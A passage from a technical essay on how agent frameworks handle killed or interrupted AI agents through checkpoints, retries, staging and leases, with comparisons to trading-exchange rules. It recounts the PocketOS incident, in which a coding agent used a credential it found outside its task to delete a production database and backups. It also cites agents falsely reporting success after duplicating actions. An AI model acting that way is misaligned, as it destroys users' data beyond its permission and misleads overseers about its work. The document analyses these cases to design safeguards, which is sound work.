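### What current frameworks save and repeat

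The table below compares five frameworks. LangGraph (from LangChain), Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Microsoft Agent Framework are for building agents, while Temporal and AWS's durable execution software run workflows of any kind. The sources are LangChain's *Durable execution*, Temporal's *Activity Definition*, ADK's *Resume stopped agents*, AWS's *Idempotency and retries* and Microsoft's documentation. For Microsoft's framework, the table also uses *Still Not Durable*, a critique by Diagrid, which has a competing product.

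| Framework and date | What it saves | What runs again on resume | Side effects it protects from repetition | What the tool's author has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's LangGraph 1.2, May 2026 | Workflow state and the results of finished tasks | The interrupted section of the workflow, from its beginning | Those inside finished tasks | Make operations idempotent where possible, with keys or checks |
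| Temporal, December 2026 | A history of events, including the results of finished steps | Any step that did not report back | Those inside finished steps | Make steps that change something idempotent |
| Google's ADK, Python 1.16 or later, November 2026 | Completed events and tool results, if the developer turns this on | The tool call that did not finish | Those of tools that returned a result | Check for and prevent harmful duplicates, such as purchases |
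| AWS durable execution, November 2026 | Records of steps starting and finishing | The interrupted step, by default | Those inside finished steps, plus interrupted ones if the developer changes a setting | Make steps safe to repeat, or change the setting |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, June 2026 | Workflow state at each checkpoint | Work after the chosen checkpoint | None after the checkpoint; Diagrid says users must prevent duplicates themselves | Write code to save a component's own state |

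Four of the five repeat an interrupted call by default and ask the tool's author to make the repeat harmless. But that author is often wrapping someone else's service and can attach an idempotency key only if the service accepts one. Temporal notes that a step that is unsafe to repeat may harm the customer's application but causes no error in Temporal's platform, so Temporal may never notice the damage.

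Temporal also promises that a workflow will observe each retried step as completed "exactly once". This promise applies to Temporal's log, but the step itself may run several times. If one step looks up a price, books a room and saves the receipt, a failure while saving the receipt causes the whole step to run again and make a second booking. Temporal and LangChain both advise developers to split such work into smaller steps.

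LangGraph's "exit" mode saves progress only when the run ends, so a hard kill partway through loses everything since the run began. The "async" mode saves while the next step is running, so a kill may lose the latest save, whereas "sync" finishes saving before the next step starts. The sample code in LangChain's guide and the Kotlin example for ADK both keep their records in memory, where a hard kill would erase them. A deployer who copies either sample needs to replace that with persistent storage.

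The frameworks also differ in how work restarts. ADK waits for a command, but Temporal retries unfinished steps automatically. Temporal's *Life Without Idempotency* explains that, by default, these retries continue until the steps succeed. This is useful after a machine failure but dangerous if an operator has killed a misbehaving agent, because another machine may pick up the same step once a time limit passes. The operator therefore has to stop the workflow in Temporal as well as the process.

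LangGraph 1.2 has a gentler stop that lets the current step finish and then saves a checkpoint. This requires the process to stay alive, so it cannot help in a hard kill. An operator who uses it on a misbehaving agent also lets the current action finish.

### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

A checkpoint can restore an agent's conversation, its plan and, if the framework saved them, its working files. Restoring these does not reverse a hotel booking the agent has already made. Microsoft's framework can resume from an earlier checkpoint, such as the sixth of ten. If the agent booked a room after the sixth, the restored agent has no memory of the booking but the hotel still holds the room, which makes a second booking more likely. Trofimov and Novikov mention a system called ACRFence, whose designers treat this kind of repetition as a possible attack.

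A framework can avoid repeating outside actions after a kill by restoring the agent's memory and files while keeping its log of those actions. Li describes AgentRewind, which treats outside calls as irreversible and replays their results from the log. If the agent had already made a booking, the restored agent receives the original booking number instead of booking again.

However, the log has to match what actually happened. Trofimov and Novikov describe an experiment in which Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents after an action, then varied both the receipt and whether the effect existed. A success receipt improved the agents' results when the effect existed and worsened them when it did not. Even a genuine receipt may be misleading, because a service may send it when it accepts a request rather than when it carries the request out. *Tracking State Footprints* therefore calls on providers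 to acknowledge when an effect is permanent and visible. Until they do, a framework should check recent log entries with the provider before giving them to a new agent.

### Telling the deployer what was in progress

The intents without results list the actions in progress when the agent was killed. Only the framework can produce this list. The airline sees the requests it received but not the hotel's, and neither knows that the agent has stopped. The deployer could search every account the agent had access to, but would not know which requests to look for. Even if the agent's own description of its actions survived, it would be unreliable, since Li found that agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had created a duplicate.

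Zhu and colleagues suggest that a framework should give a person a report of the exact requests, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work, the permitted next actions and the resources already used. For the trip, the report might include the flight and hotel booking numbers and a record that the agent requested a card charge at 10:00:00 with key K and received no reply. It would also include K's expiry time and list the confirmation email as not sent. An employee could then look up one payment instead of investigating the whole trip.

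The list is complete only if the framework waits for each intent to reach storage before calling the tool. AWS's default setting starts writing the record and runs the step without waiting, so a kill before the record is stored can leave a charge that is missing from the log. The deployer also needs to be able to read the log without restarting the agent, especially if the agent was misbehaving.

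### Tools that nobody has classified

Framework developers can object that they cannot know which of thousands of third-party tools are safe to repeat. A tool called "update" might set a value, which is harmless to do twice, or add to a value, in which case repeating it would add the amount again. This objection is partly valid, and it helps explain why framework developers leave the problem to tool authors.

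A framework can avoid repeating a tool call without classifying the tool, by refusing to retry any interrupted call automatically unless somebody has declared that call safe. AWS already offers this as an option for each step. Its software waits for storage to confirm the start record before running the step. If it later finds that record without a result, it raises an error instead of running the step again. The developer also has to turn off ordinary retries. AWS says this combination makes a step run exactly once, but "at most once" would be more accurate, because a kill just after the start record means the step never runs.

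A framework can also require developers to declare how their code will run. According to Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, developers must state whether each part of a LangGraph workflow runs as a separate step with its own retry rules or directly inside the workflow. This doesn't tell the framework whether an action is safe to repeat, but a framework could require developers to declare that too.

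Not retrying an interrupted action avoids duplicating it but can leave it undone. A contributor to *When is it okay for an activity to not be idempotent?*, a discussion on Temporal's user forum, explains that the action may never have happened, so the workflow then has to abandon it, try it again or do something else. Xu's system made the same trade-off. It did not mark actions as finished without saved evidence, and when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. Hard kills should leave fewer actions unresolved, because only calls in progress are in doubt. An agent that calls one tool at a time leaves at most one per kill.

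The objection therefore justifies leaving some tasks unfinished, but not repeating unclassified actions by default. The safer default creates extra work mainly for the deployer, who has to provide someone to settle doubtful tool calls or declare in advance which tools the framework may retry. Tools that only read data are easy to declare. If a payment service has neither idempotency keys nor a reliable way to check a payment's status, the person settling the call may have to phone the provider.

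## Staging: holding an action back until it is confirmed

Staging holds an action, such as a payment, until it is confirmed. If a hard kill comes during the wait, the operator finds a pending payment that someone can still cancel. This postpones the problem of finding out whether the payment has already gone through, which can mean phoning the provider.

### Four common forms

| Form | Who holds the pending item | What a hard kill leaves before the final step | What happens if nobody acts |
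|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, then send | The mail service, or an outbox that the framework keeps outside the agent's process | An unsent message | Nobody receives it |
| Authorise, then capture | The bank that issued the card, with a record at the payment service | A hold on money that the customer cannot spend | The hold eventually lapses and the customer pays nothing |
| Plan, then apply | The tool provider, or software the deployer runs | A list of proposed changes | Nothing changes |
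| Delete, with a recovery period | The tool provider | Data marked for deletion | The provider deletes the data |

Card payments have staging built in. A merchant can first *authorise* a payment, which reserves the money, and later *capture* it, which takes the money. In the trip example, the agent could authorise the payment before booking anything and capture it once both bookings had succeeded. If the agent were killed between the two steps, the traveller would not be charged, but the reserved money would be unavailable for a while.

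People who manage servers and databases commonly plan changes before applying them. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, head of solutions at the software hosting company Railway, describes one example. In Railway's dashboard, users can add a service or remove a database, review the combined changes and discard any of them, and nothing takes effect until they press a button to deploy. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announces a similar review for users who edit settings from the command line. If the agent's machine carries out an approved plan one change at a time, a kill can leave the plan only partly carried out, but a provider working from its own stored copy can finish without the agent.

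Unlike the other forms of staging, deletion with a recovery period goes ahead unless someone objects, so killing the agent does not cancel it. The operator has to know about the deletion and undo it before the period ends, which is another use for the framework's log of requests.

A kill can also come while the agent is confirming a staged action. As with an ordinary request, the restarted framework then cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived. But the service has already given the pending item an identifier, such as draft 17, so the framework can look it up and see whether it is still a draft. If the service lets each item take effect only once, the framework can also safely repeat the instruction to send it. A kill during the earlier request to stage the action may leave two drafts or two holds on the card, which is a nuisance but better than two emails or two charges.

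Staging offers little protection against a mistaken agent if the same agent confirms the action. An agent that writes a draft and sends it a second later leaves the operator almost no time to step in. The deployer therefore needs to have a person or a separate program confirm the action, using a credential that the agent does not have.

### Inside the service or in front of it

A tool provider can stage actions inside its own service for every caller, whatever software the caller uses. It can also reserve a seat or a sum of money while the action is pending. However, it cannot see the rest of the task, such as whether another company's booking for the same trip succeeded.

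The framework developer or the deployer can instead place a layer of software between the agent and its tools. This layer receives the requests for the whole trip and works with services that have no staging of their own. But it can only hold back the booking request and cannot reserve the seat, which may be gone or cost more by the time the request is sent.

### Cordon's commit rule

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a layer that treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's changes to files go into a private copy of the workspace, called shadow state, and its messages and other outside requests wait in an outbox. The agent can read its own changes, but nobody else sees them yet. Cordon then checks everything together and either commits it or discards it, under this rule:

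commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

In words, Cordon may commit task *T* only if:

- the task is valid under the current constraints *C*, meaning the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy;
- the external effects *E* are all still waiting in the outbox;
- Cordon can still reverse the local writes *W* and deletions *D*.

The validity check covers the whole task because steps can look harmless on their own. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal something derived from the key. Cordon records which earlier results each step used, so it can trace the message back to the log before releasing it.

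The main experiment used 45 tasks, each containing a risky action such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the risky action took effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while imitations of nine existing defences, each tested on five of the tasks, stopped 14 in total, missed 26 and detected five too late. The comparison somewhat overstates Cordon's advantage, because Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for and tested the other defences separately, whereas a deployer would normally combine several.

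Chen and colleagues also tested how well Cordon reverses local changes. In 15 trials of scripted mistakes, it left no unwanted changes, and the task could continue every time. The restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never continue. A more thorough combination of Git commands succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials but failed to restore changed file permissions.

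For a hard kill, the useful part of the design is what Cordon does on restarting:

| State when the crash came | What Cordon does next |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of anything having run | Aborts the task |
| Partway through running commands | Asks a person to review it |
| Checking validity | Checks again |
| Check passed and list of changes saved | Finishes if the files still match the list, and otherwise rolls back |
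| External request already sent | Does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Chen and colleagues report no measurements of kills at each of these points. As the last row shows, staging stops helping once a request leaves the outbox. Cordon, like any other framework, then needs an idempotency key or a reliable read-back from the tool provider.

### How Atomix decides what to hold

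Holding every outside request until the end of a task would make many tasks impossible, since an agent can hardly plan a trip without knowing which flights it has. Atomix, the system the trip example comes from, therefore holds only some actions. Mohammadi and colleagues sort actions by whether they can be undone and whether the layer can postpone them.

| Kind of effect | Example | When Atomix runs it | What Atomix does if the task fails |
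|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A database change | At once | Restores the old value |
| Reversible at a cost | A hotel booking with a cancellation fee | At once | Cancels it and loses the fee |
| Bufferable | A write to a local file | When the task commits | Discards it |
| Irreversible | An email or a bank transfer | When the task commits | Discards the unsent request |

When Atomix holds an email, it tells the agent that the message is queued, and the agent carries on. It sends the email after the task's other steps have succeeded and any earlier work on the same resources has finished. Each task *T* has a position *e*(*T*) in a common order, and each resource *r* has a marker, frontier(*r*). Atomix advances the marker to a position only when every earlier task that uses *r* has ended. Task *T* can commit once frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource it has read or changed. Two agents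 changing the same reservation therefore commit in order, without delaying agents that work on other reservations.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how well Atomix holds back irreversible actions by giving it 500 emails that it should not send, for example because a tool had failed or a different plan had been chosen. Atomix sent none of them. A system that relied on compensation sent 400, and one that restored checkpoints and retried sent 200. All the systems delivered the other 500 emails, which they were supposed to send. Two older designs also sent no wrong emails, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

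Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from faults. When 30% of tool calls failed, it finished 57% of customer service tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Most alternatives finished between 0% and 7%, but restoring checkpoints finished 53%. With 30 tasks per system, the difference between Atomix and restoring checkpoints could easily be chance.

Mohammadi and colleagues also ran small tests in which they killed a process at four different points, with 50 trials at each. No trial produced a duplicate. If the kill came before the action ran, the action never happened, even when Atomix had already logged it as pending. That suits an operator who wants the agent stopped, but not a customer expecting an email. The tests used a local database on one machine, so they provide little evidence about kills during a request to another company's service.

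Atomix depends on someone labelling each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 wrong emails went out. Holding an action back also doesn't establish that the action is a good idea. In a separate test with 22 invalid actions of the kind a deployer might want to forbid, Atomix released all 22. It released none after the researchers added their own check.

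### Where an outside layer breaks

A queued acknowledgement is enough for an email, because the agent seldom needs anything back. But if the layer holds back a hotel reservation, the agent has no booking number to put in the confirmation email and doesn't know whether the hotel has a room. Atomix avoids this by making reservations immediately, but then a hard kill that stops the layer leaves real reservations that the layer can't cancel. Only the hotel can offer a provisional booking with a real booking number and a room set aside.

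The layer also has no effect on requests that do not pass through it, a limit both papers acknowledge. A colleague may change the same booking on the hotel's website, or the agent may reach the service another way, such as by typing a command that contacts it directly. A layer that recognises a tool called "delete database" may receive only a call to a tool called "run command". Cordon therefore runs commands in an enclosed environment with no network access except to destinations the deployer has allowed. This closes the route, but the deployer has to list every destination that legitimate commands need.

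Finally, the kill may stop the staging layer itself. Pending actions are lost if the outbox is only in memory. Storing it on disk preserves them, but a kill during their release can still leave some sent and others not. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a layer cannot make two irreversible actions at different companies happen together. An email may go out just before the bank rejects the transfer that it announces. Preventing this would require both providers to support a shared procedure for preparing and confirming actions, which ordinary mail and web services do not.

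### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. PocketOS was the deployer, and Railway was the tool provider. The framework was Cursor, Anysphere's programming tool with a built-in agent, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, searched for an access token that would allow this, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete`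 request, which deleted the volume holding the live database and Railway's backups of that volume in nine seconds, by Crane's account.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The request itself is not in dispute, since Abdelwahab published the same command in Railway's account of the incident.

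The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest customers were no longer in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Railway's dashboard already had the safeguard that would have prevented this, since volumes deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The older API that the agent called deleted the volume at once. According to Abdelwahab, that API also deleted the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable, but Railway kept separate disaster-recovery copies elsewhere and recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's post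 of 27 April announcing the recovery. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, though some reports give other dates. Crane's post calls 23 April "the day before our incident", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives the 24th. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* shows his first post about the deletion dated 25 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) has "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, when the organisation's incident monitor recorded the case. It also mentions a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is the time that had passed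 without an answer from Railway about recovery.

Nobody killed this agent, and killing it would not have saved the data. The deletion was a single request, so stopping the process once the request was sent would not have reversed it, and nine seconds is too short for a person to notice and react. But Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the dashboard's 48-hour delay had applied to this request, he could have stopped the agent and cancelled the deletion.

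Each of the four parties could have prevented the loss or made it smaller.

| Party | What it could have done | What it said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, tool provider | Delayed deletion for every caller, offered tokens limited to particular operations, and kept customers' backups apart from the volume | The chief executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible"; Abdelwahab described the missing delay and the changes made |
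| Anysphere, framework developer | Held commands that contact outside services until a person approved them, or blocked them | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement |
| Anthropic, model developer | Trained the model to ask before deleting something or using a credential it had not received for the task | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement |
| PocketOS, deployer | Kept the token where the agent could not read it, and kept a recent backup with another company | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and wrote that he would not have stored the token had he known its powers |

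Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers narrower tokens and that the one in this case had the widest scope, though he conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critique of both companies, adds that Railway's narrowest token covers one environment but allows any operation there. Limiting the token to the test environment would therefore have protected the live database, but a token for managing the live website's domains could still have deleted it. PocketOS could have guarded the token better, but only Railway could have offered one limited to changing domains.

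Crane also demanded that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. Typing the name works on a web page but adds little to a programming interface, because the program that requests the deletion can fill in the name. A text message to the owner is stronger, but it would halt every automated script that legitimately removes old volumes. A delay lets those scripts continue and still leaves time to object. It works only if the agent's token cannot skip the delay and someone learns of the deletion in time, so the provider should notify the owner when the delay starts.

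### What staging costs

Cordon increased the average task time by 23%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when every request was approved. When the approver rejected risky actions, tasks ended early and took slightly less time than without Cordon. Fixed policies made the approval decisions, so these figures do not include time spent waiting for a person to respond. All 45 tasks contained something risky, so a deployer whose agents mostly do harmless work should not expect the same time savings.

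Another drawback of repeated approval requests is that people may start approving them without reading, though none of these experiments measured this. In a comment under the Tom's Hardware report, a reader claims that many newer programmers set their agents to confirm everything automatically. This is only an anecdote, but deployers who want an agent to work overnight have a clear incentive to do the same, because otherwise the agent may stop and wait for an answer.

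Framework developers can reduce the number of approval requests people receive. Cordon requested 45 approvals across 45 tasks when the policy was to approve everything, and it could show the whole chain of steps behind each request. Atomix holds irreversible actions without asking anyone and releases them when its own conditions are met. A framework can also use MCP's optional label for destructive tools to decide which calls a person should review, if the provider has set the label correctly.

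Delays take less attention than questions, because people have to step in only when something has gone wrong. But delays also require the provider to store deleted data for longer, and a customer who needs to remove leaked personal information may not want to wait two days. Holding an email for ten minutes is often acceptable, but delaying a hotel booking that long may lose the room.

Where an action is staged also determines who can switch the staging off. A deployer can turn off the confirmation in its own framework, which removes it for every service the agent uses, but Railway's delay would still apply. This is a strong reason, for deletions in particular, to put the delay in the provider's service, where it covers careless deployers and requests that bypass the framework, including a command sent with a token from a forgotten file.

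## Expiry: making unfinished effects end by themselves

A customer has to notice a delayed deletion in time to stop it, but expiry works even if nobody is paying attention. If an airline holds a seat only while the framework keeps renewing the hold, a hard kill stops the renewals and the seat goes back on sale, even if the operator never knew it was held.

Computer scientists call a right that lapses in this way a *lease*. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed it for networks where workstations keep copies of a central server's files. A workstation with a ten-second lease could use its copy for ten seconds without checking with the server again, and the server would not change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation did not respond, the server had to wait only until the lease ran out. It did not need to find out whether the workstation had crashed,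 lost its connection or merely slowed down. An airline dealing with an agent has the same problem, because it cannot tell which of these has happened when the agent stops responding.

### How long an effect outlives the agent

Suppose the airline holds a seat on a 60-second lease and the framework renews it every 20 seconds, resetting the timer to 60 each time. If the kill comes right after a renewal, the airline holds the seat for another 60 seconds. If it comes just before the next renewal, 20 seconds have passed and 40 remain. In general, a lease of length *L* renewed every *R* seconds ends between *L* − *R* and *L* seconds after a kill.

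The same arithmetic applies when the agent is alive but its computer freezes. The agent never loses the seat if the freeze lasts less than 40 seconds, and always loses it if the freeze lasts more than 60. With a 50-second freeze, it loses the seat about half the time, depending on when the freeze starts. Because the airline can't distinguish a killed agent from a frozen one, a lease that frees the seat sooner after a kill also frees it after a shorter freeze.

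| Lease | Renewed every | Time from kill to release | Freeze that never loses the seat | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 to 15 seconds | under 10 seconds | 720 |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 to 60 seconds | under 40 seconds | 180 |
| 10 minutes | 200 seconds | 6 min 40 s to 10 min | under 6 min 40 s | 18 |

The middle row is close to a real setting. Kraken's *Dead man's switch*, a guide for programs that trade futures on the cryptocurrency exchange, recommends a 60-second timer and a renewal every 15 to 20 seconds.

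These figures assume that renewals arrive immediately. If the framework sent one just before the kill and the network delayed it by ten seconds, the hold could last 70 seconds after the kill. The framework should also treat the lease as slightly shorter than the airline does. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time the grant takes to arrive and an allowance for any difference between the two clocks. If the grant takes one second and the clocks may differ by two, the framework can rely on the seat for only 57 of the 60 seconds. An agent that relies on the full 60 may charge the traveller's card for a seat the airline has just released.

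Longer leases need fewer renewals, but the benefit shrinks quickly. In Gray and Cheriton's example, keeping copies up to date with a ten-second lease took a tenth of the traffic that checking at every use would have taken, and longer leases reduced it little further.

### Who enforces, renews and chooses

Only the party that holds the resource can enforce expiry once the agent and its framework are dead. The deployer could run a separate monitoring program to cancel abandoned seat reservations, but that program would need its own credentials and an up-to-date list of the agent's reservations, and it could also crash.

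The framework sends the renewals, and they have to stop when the agent stops. If the framework developer puts them in a separate background program, it may survive the kill and hold the seat indefinitely. If they run on a simple timer inside the agent's process, they will continue even when the agent is stuck in a loop. A better rule is to renew only while the task is making progress, with a limit on how long the framework will wait for the model to finish a step. The model is a poor choice for sending renewals because it cannot send one while working on something else.

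The deployer should choose the duration because it knows how long the task takes and how quickly it restarts killed tasks, but the provider should set limits. If a restart takes five minutes, an agent with a 60-second lease will lose the seat every time it is killed. The provider needs an upper limit because it cannot sell a seat while holding it for someone else. In Kraken's *Cancel All Orders After X*, which covers ordinary cryptocurrency trading, the limit is just under a day.

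The provider also has to decide what happens to leases if its own system crashes. Gray and Cheriton's server honours the leases it granted before the crash. The simplest way to do this is to record the length of the longest lease and make no changes for that long after the server restarts. Kraken instead cancels every order with an active timer when its trading system comes back.

### Holds, machines, jobs and credentials

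Many of the effects that agents leave behind have a fixed deadline or none at all, rather than a renewable lease.

| What the agent leaves | Who can make it expire | What happens without expiry | Harm if it expires too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hold on a card | The bank that issued the card | The customer cannot spend the money | A merchant that has already delivered may not get paid |
| A reserved seat or room | The airline or hotel | Nobody else can book it | A restarted agent finds it gone |
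| A rented cloud machine | The cloud provider | The bill keeps growing | A long calculation loses its progress |
| A scheduled job | The service that runs the schedule | The job repeats, perhaps for years | A nightly backup stops |
| An access credential | The service that accepts it | Anyone who finds it can use it | A restarted agent cannot cancel the old one's bookings |

A fixed deadline ends the effect eventually, but killing the agent does not make it end sooner. If a bank releases a hold seven days after the authorisation and the agent is killed on the first day, the customer waits another six days. A renewable hold could end within minutes of the kill, but card payments would need a way for the merchant's software to send renewals.

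When a cloud machine expires, the provider can switch it off but keep its disk. This stops most of the cost and reduces the harm if the machine was still needed, because a restarted agent can continue from the saved files.

When a credential expires, the agent can't use it to start new actions, but existing effects continue, so a machine started with a one-hour credential may run for months. Expiry still limits the damage an agent can do with a credential it finds by accident. If the PocketOS token had expired when the work on web domains ended, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. The deployer should keep a separate credential for cleaning up, because the agent's own may have expired by the time anyone tries to cancel its bookings.

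Expiry can also make a stored reply misleading. Suppose a restarted agent repeats an airline reservation request with its original idempotency key. The airline's service may return the stored reply confirming the hold, even though the hold has lapsed. The framework therefore needs to save the hold's deadline with the booking number and query the airline if the deadline has passed.

When a task involves several providers, their deadlines may not match. For example, an airline may release a seat on Tuesday while a hotel holds the room until Friday and then charges for it. The framework has to request deadlines that fit together, or the deployer may pay for the room even though the traveller no longer has a flight.

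### When silence should not mean stop

A provider that sets a deadline also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. A held seat lapses, whereas Railway's delayed deletion goes ahead. The better default depends on whether it does more harm to end something that someone still needs or to continue something that nobody wants.

Effects that protect somebody should usually continue after the agent stops. Suppose a trading agent owns bitcoin and has left an order with an exchange to sell if the price falls below a certain level. The agent's machine fails at two in the morning, and a minute later a timer cancels all of the agent's orders, including this one. If the price then collapses, the owner still has the bitcoin, which the cancelled order would have sold.

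Expiry can do harm even when the client is working properly. Kraken recommends turning the timer off before scheduled maintenance, because otherwise the exchange will cancel all the client's orders when trading resumes.

A provider can let clients label each effect instead of applying one default to everything. Deribit, a cryptocurrency exchange, explains in *Cancel on Disconnect* that it cancels only the orders the client has tagged for cancellation and leaves the rest open. The trader in the example could leave the protective order untagged. *Cancel on disconnect support*, a list of exchanges from the software company Trading Technologies, describes a coarser choice at Cboe's futures exchange, where firms can cancel all orders, only those for the current day, or none. Agent tools could offer similar labels. Someone has to set the label when the agent creates the effect, because nobody may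 be available to decide after the kill.

### How exchanges handle a lost connection

In automated trading, companies have already written down who does what when a program dies. A trading firm's program places orders, which are offers to buy or sell, and an exchange keeps them open until someone accepts them or the firm withdraws them. If the program dies, the orders stay open, and other traders can accept them after the price has moved against the firm. Under a service called *cancel-on-disconnect*, the exchange cancels a firm's open orders when the firm's connection drops.

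CME Group, which runs large futures exchanges in the United States, sometimes disconnects a misbehaving trading program. CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* explains that the program's orders then stay active unless cancel-on-disconnect is enabled. If it isn't, the trader has to cancel them with a separate tool or have a registered contact phone the exchange. Similarly, if an operator kills an agent without cancelling its bookings, the bookings stay active until someone cancels them separately.

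CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes how the exchange cancels a trading firm's orders when it loses contact with the firm's program. The program sends regular messages, called heartbeats, at an interval the firm chooses. If the exchange receives nothing for longer than that interval, it sends a test message. If no reply arrives by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. The service is on by default for new connections, and only an administrator at the *clearing firm*, which guarantees the trader's obligations, can request a change. Orders meant to stay open until a later date or until the trader cancels them are exempt. After reconnecting, the trader has to re-enter any cancelled orders it still wants.

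This procedure applies only to involuntary disconnections. If a program logs out properly, CME Group leaves its orders open because it assumes the firm meant to keep them. A framework that shuts an agent down cleanly would therefore have to cancel unwanted orders first, whereas the exchange would cancel them after a hard kill.

Other exchanges wait for different lengths of time before cancelling orders. According to Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, its US stock exchanges cancel a firm's orders after two heartbeat intervals without a message, with each interval lasting at least five seconds. By the lease arithmetic, a firm that uses the shortest interval and sends a message every five seconds would have its orders cancelled 5 to 10 seconds after a kill. Cboe tells firms to choose the interval based on the speed and reliability of their connection. The cryptocurrency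 exchange Bybit cancels orders after ten seconds without a reconnection by default, according to its *Set Disconnect Cancel All*.

An exchange also has to deal with late commits, such as an order that arrives after it has cancelled the others. Under *Cancel on Disconnect*, TMX, which operates the Toronto Stock Exchange, blocks new orders on the connection once the cancellation starts. In Kraken's ordinary market, a timer that has run out stays off until the client sets it again, so it would not cancel a late order. A tool provider that offers expiry to agents should follow TMX's approach and refuse delayed requests from the old session.

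### What the trading rules require

Law in the European Union and the United States gives trading firms, exchanges and brokers separate duties.

| Party | Rule | What it has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm in the EU | Regulation 2017/589, Article 12 | Cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue it uses |
| Trading venue in the EU | Regulation 2017/584, Article 18 | Cancel a member's unexecuted orders in specified circumstances |
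| Broker in the US | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Reject orders that are too large, wrongly priced or apparently duplicated before they reach the market |

The firm's duty comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which uses "kill functionality" to mean the ability to cancel orders, not to stop the program that placed them. Article 14 separately requires the firm to be able to shut down the program without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and investments left behind.

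Article 12 requires the firm to be able to identify which program, trader or client was responsible for each order, so that it can cancel the right ones. Article 17 requires it to compare its trading logs with the records of the venues and its other business partners. Under Article 4, the firm remains fully responsible even if it bought the software from another company, which in agent terms makes the deployer responsible for the framework.

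The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to be able to cancel a member's orders in three circumstances:

- the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself;
- the venue's list of open orders contains duplicates placed by mistake;
- the venue's operator or a regulator has suspended the member.

A firm whose system has just failed could use the first of these. Article 18 does not require cancellation every time a connection is lost, but Article 9 requires venues to make their members test the cancel-on-disconnect command before connecting a new or substantially changed system.

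The American rule applies earlier, before an order reaches the exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. They must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, for example, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule does not require brokers to cancel orders that are already open, so it would not help with an order left behind by a killed program.

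It is clearer about who controls the safeguard. The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives its staff's views, allows a broker to use an exchange's tools. The broker must still control those tools and check for itself that they are properly designed, rather than rely on a supplier's assurance.

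CME Group's *CME Cancel on Disconnect Request* (2021), which the customer and the clearing firm both sign, excludes the exchange's liability for losses arising from the customer's use of the service. So although CME enforces the expiry, it does not have to pay when a cancellation goes wrong.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

A trading firm connects to a limited number of venues and can test its software with each one beforehand. EU venues must also vet their members, review them every year and be able to expel them. A hotel that receives a booking from an agent has usually done none of this and may have no prior relationship with the deployer. Trading orders are also standardized, so cancelling one means much the same thing at every exchange. Cancelling a hotel room, a cloud machine or a scheduled email involves a different operation in each case, with different consequences.

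Even in trading, these safeguards can leave a task half finished. A firm may buy on one exchange and plan to sell on another at a slightly higher price. If its program stops after the purchase, cancel-on-disconnect removes the sell order, and the firm still holds an investment it meant to sell within a second.

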